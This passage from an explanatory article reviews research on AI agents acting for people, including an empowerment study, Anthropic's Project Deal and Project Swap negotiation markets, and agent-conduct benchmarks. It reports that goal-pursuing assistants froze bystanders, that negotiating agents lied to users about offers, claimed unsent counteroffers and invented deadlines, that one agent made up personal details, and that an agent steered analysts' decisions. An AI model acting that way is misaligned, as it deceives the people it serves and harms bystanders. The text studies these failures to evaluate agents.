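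They also suggest combining the approach with goal inference. The AI could start by giving weight to many goals, then shift weight towards those that the person's behaviour supports. The couple's preparations for a child would then count for more than holidays they might never take. But the founder's purchases would shift weight away from evening trade, which she has never considered, so the AI would have to keep some weight on goals it has no evidence for.

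### What happens to everyone else

The city's cap makes licences scarce, so if the assistant buys one to keep the founder's options open, another business may lose the chance to use it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants affect such bystanders by generating 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that moved at random.

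| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised user's empowerment | Assistant pursued user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts even a tiny reduction, so an assistant with no systematic effect could produce a figure near 50% by chance. Most of the figures are therefore weak evidence of harm, but the 96% is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander. An assistant maximising empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it gained less from freezing them.

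In the grids with the greatest loss of empowerment, some assistants pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull it back, and stayed on the goal themselves. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not help the user. None of the assistants' objectives gave any weight to the bystander.

Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on another 110 grids. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint objective raised it in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which becomes less realistic with more bystanders.

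An AI that followed Heitzig and Potham's formula would instead protect whoever has the least power. If the founder already has many options and a struggling café needs the last licence to stay open, the AI might leave the licence for the café. That may be fair, but the AI would no longer be acting only for the founder.

### When a rival commits first

Waiting has a running cost even if nobody else takes the licence. In the first section's example, which left this cost out, waiting did better than buying on the assistant's estimate unless the chance of losing the licence was above 0.5. With a running cost of 2, buying becomes better once that chance is above 0.3.

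A competitor can make flexibility less valuable by reacting to it. Suppose the founder's street can support only one profitable evening café. If she buys a licence and visibly prepares to open, a rival stays away, and evening trade is worth 30 to her if she likes it and nothing if she doesn't. If she keeps both the oven and the licence available, the rival sees her hesitate and opens first. Evening trade is then worth only 12 to her if she likes it, while the oven is still worth 10. If there is a 50% chance that she will like evenings, committing is worth 15 on average and keeping both options is worth 11. Committing is better if that chance is above about 36%.

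An assistant that counts her options would choose the 11, because it sees two possible outcomes instead of one. Kreps's rule fails here because the items on the longer menu are worth less to her when the rival can see that she hasn't chosen.

The same problem affects Christiano's hope that people can gather flexible influence now and decide later what to use it for. Suppose a group that keeps its resources flexible earns 7% a year, while a rival with a fixed goal can invest in specialised projects that earn 10%. If each starts with half the resources, the flexible group's share falls to about 30% after thirty years. If it starts with 99%, it still has about 98% after the same period.

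## Claude agents that traded for 69 people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) directly tested assistants that act on their own estimates by giving them people's money to spend and asking those people afterwards how the assistants had done. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might like to buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system. Once trading began, they never consulted the people they served, even to approve a deal, which Anthropic does not recommend for agents in the real world.

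The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the agents in it made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after they answered a survey. Then they met and exchanged the goods.

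### What a stronger agent was worth

The table shows the estimated advantage of having Opus rather than Haiku. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equal.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus | Chance if equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more per item | 3.0% |
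| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less per item | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of $2.50 matters. Some gaps were much wider. The same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same seller in two of the markets, for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after letting several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The averages may overstate Opus's skill at bargaining, since the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

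People's bargaining instructions to their agents mattered less. Some wanted a friendly approach, and others wanted very low opening offers. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the gap. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

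### What the participants noticed

In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Averages like these can hide unfair deals. If the two ends of the scale stood for unfair to the seller and unfair to the buyer, an agent that sold for too little and also paid too much would get ratings on both sides of 4, and they would still average about 4.

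The participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would come up about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show that nobody can tell the difference, because the same split is compatible with anything from about 40% to nearly 80% of such people preferring the Opus result.

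There was also little to notice. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so the price differences come to roughly $14 per person, spread over five or six deals. People couldn't see from their bundles which deals Haiku had failed to make. And the 11 who preferred Haiku's result weren't necessarily wrong, because a price comparison doesn't measure how much they wanted what they got.

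Even so, these people were in a better position to judge than most principals, who see one result and have nothing to compare it with. A seller who knows only that her broken bicycle sold for $38 has no obvious reason to complain, so her satisfaction is weak evidence about her agent's strategy. The bakery founder's satisfaction would probably be misleading. She will be pleased if her assistant buys the oven, because she never sees the evening trade she missed. If it buys the licence instead, it will have to explain the missing oven at once, perhaps a year before anyone knows whether the licence was a good idea.

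The goods in Project Deal were familiar things like bicycles and ping-pong balls, and no agent had to value a resource its principal had overlooked. The participants were all Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they were probably more willing than most people to let Claude spend their money. They also rated their bundles before receiving anything, so the survey measured only what they thought of a list of trades.

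One participant found at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste remarkably well from such a short interview, but he had little use for a second identical board. The agent could have avoided this by asking, since the participant knew he owned a snowboard and could have said so in a few words.

### Agents that could ask

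Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when agents can consult the people they represent. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models across seven games, such as selling a used car or dividing camping supplies. In one version, the agent began with a full written description of what its user wanted. In another, it had to learn this from the user, who was played by a language model. The agent could consult the user before and during the bargaining, and the user had to approve the final deal.

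Having a user to consult raised the payout by 13.7% on average. When the user took part only in the opening conversation and answered everything later with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", the gain was 7.0%. When the user gave only such answers from the start, there was no gain. Project Deal's interviews resemble the opening conversation, so these figures suggest that its agents would have done better if they could have asked more questions later. However, Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero, and the models showed no significant gain in the two games that depend most on finding trades that suit both sides.

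The agents also treated their users badly in 14.3% of the games. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers they never sent, or invented deadlines to get a deal approved. The users could not read the messages between the agents, and they could not have detected the misconduct from the payouts, because it was unrelated to how much an agent earned. Another language model identified the misconduct from the full transcripts, so the rate depends on that model's judgement.

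Something similar happened in Project Deal, where two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent made up details, including a recent move to a new home. The outing still went ahead, so nobody had a reason to check them.

Anthropic is now considering how often negotiating agents should seek guidance from their users, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the *Financial Times*. Pan and colleagues' results support consulting users more often, at least about their preferences. But each simulated user had an exact formula for the value of every outcome, and the founder has no such formula for the licence.

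### Advice that people take for their own view

The person an agent serves may also fail to notice that it has shaped their decision. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional data analysts used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. The work required four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A hidden coin toss determined which option the agent would argue for, and the researchers barred it from misleading anyone.

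The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, but would have picked it about 50% of the time without its influence. When the agent disagreed with a view they had already stated, they switched 60% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

In the bakery example, explaining stopped being worthwhile if a slanted account swayed more than half of the founders who would otherwise have said "oven". A coin toss decided which side of each question the agent took, yet the agent appears to have changed about 72% of the choices that would have gone the other way. An ordinary assistant would probably sway fewer people, since the researchers had deliberately strengthened this agent's preferences. Analysts working with the AI also finished faster and made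 fewer serious mistakes, so they could have been right to value its help without realising which of their conclusions depended on the coin toss.

People can also turn down good proposals. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation experiment in which participants could use a highly capable AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. It reports that the AI's proposals created more total gain for the parties than people's own proposals did. When the AI only advised or coached, people changed, overrode or ignored its suggestions, and their trades became more like the ones people usually made without it. Delegating avoided this, and there were signs that people who delegated did better individually. But a proposal that is best for the group can still be bad for one member, so some of the people who rejected the AI's suggestions may have had good reason.

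### Other ways to judge the work

Researchers can avoid relying on satisfaction by setting a standard in advance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that bargain over supply contracts with a theoretical equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium gives reference values for when the parties should agree and how they should divide the gains. Researchers can then see whether an agent created value for the firm it represents, gave value away to the other side, or destroyed value by delaying or by accepting a contract worse than no deal.

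*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks an agent's conduct as well as its results. It turns five duties that a representative owes a client into automatic checks on the negotiation record. Its main score includes three of these duties, and a negotiation counts as a success only if the agent reached the correct outcome without breaching any of the three. An agent that invented a deadline and still got a good price could receive high ratings in a satisfaction survey, but a check of the record is more likely to catch the false deadline.

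Both methods require somebody to know the correct outcome. In the bakery case, an auditor could check from the record whether the assistant had told the founder about the cap and described it accurately, but not whether buying the licence was right for her.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, comes somewhat closer to the founder's problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would have got 22 or 23 right.

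Once trading started, the agents bargained well. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. When the researchers repeated the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. NDTV Profit reports that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their own principals, while more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone would get one.

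Someone choosing an unfamiliar book is a little like the founder choosing between an oven and a licence, because she can't be sure how much she will enjoy it. But the 61% measures agreement with what people expected to enjoy. If an agent ranked a novel first that its principal had ranked last, this would count as a mistake even if the novel later became her favourite. Asking people to rank the books again after reading them would show how often the agents had been right.
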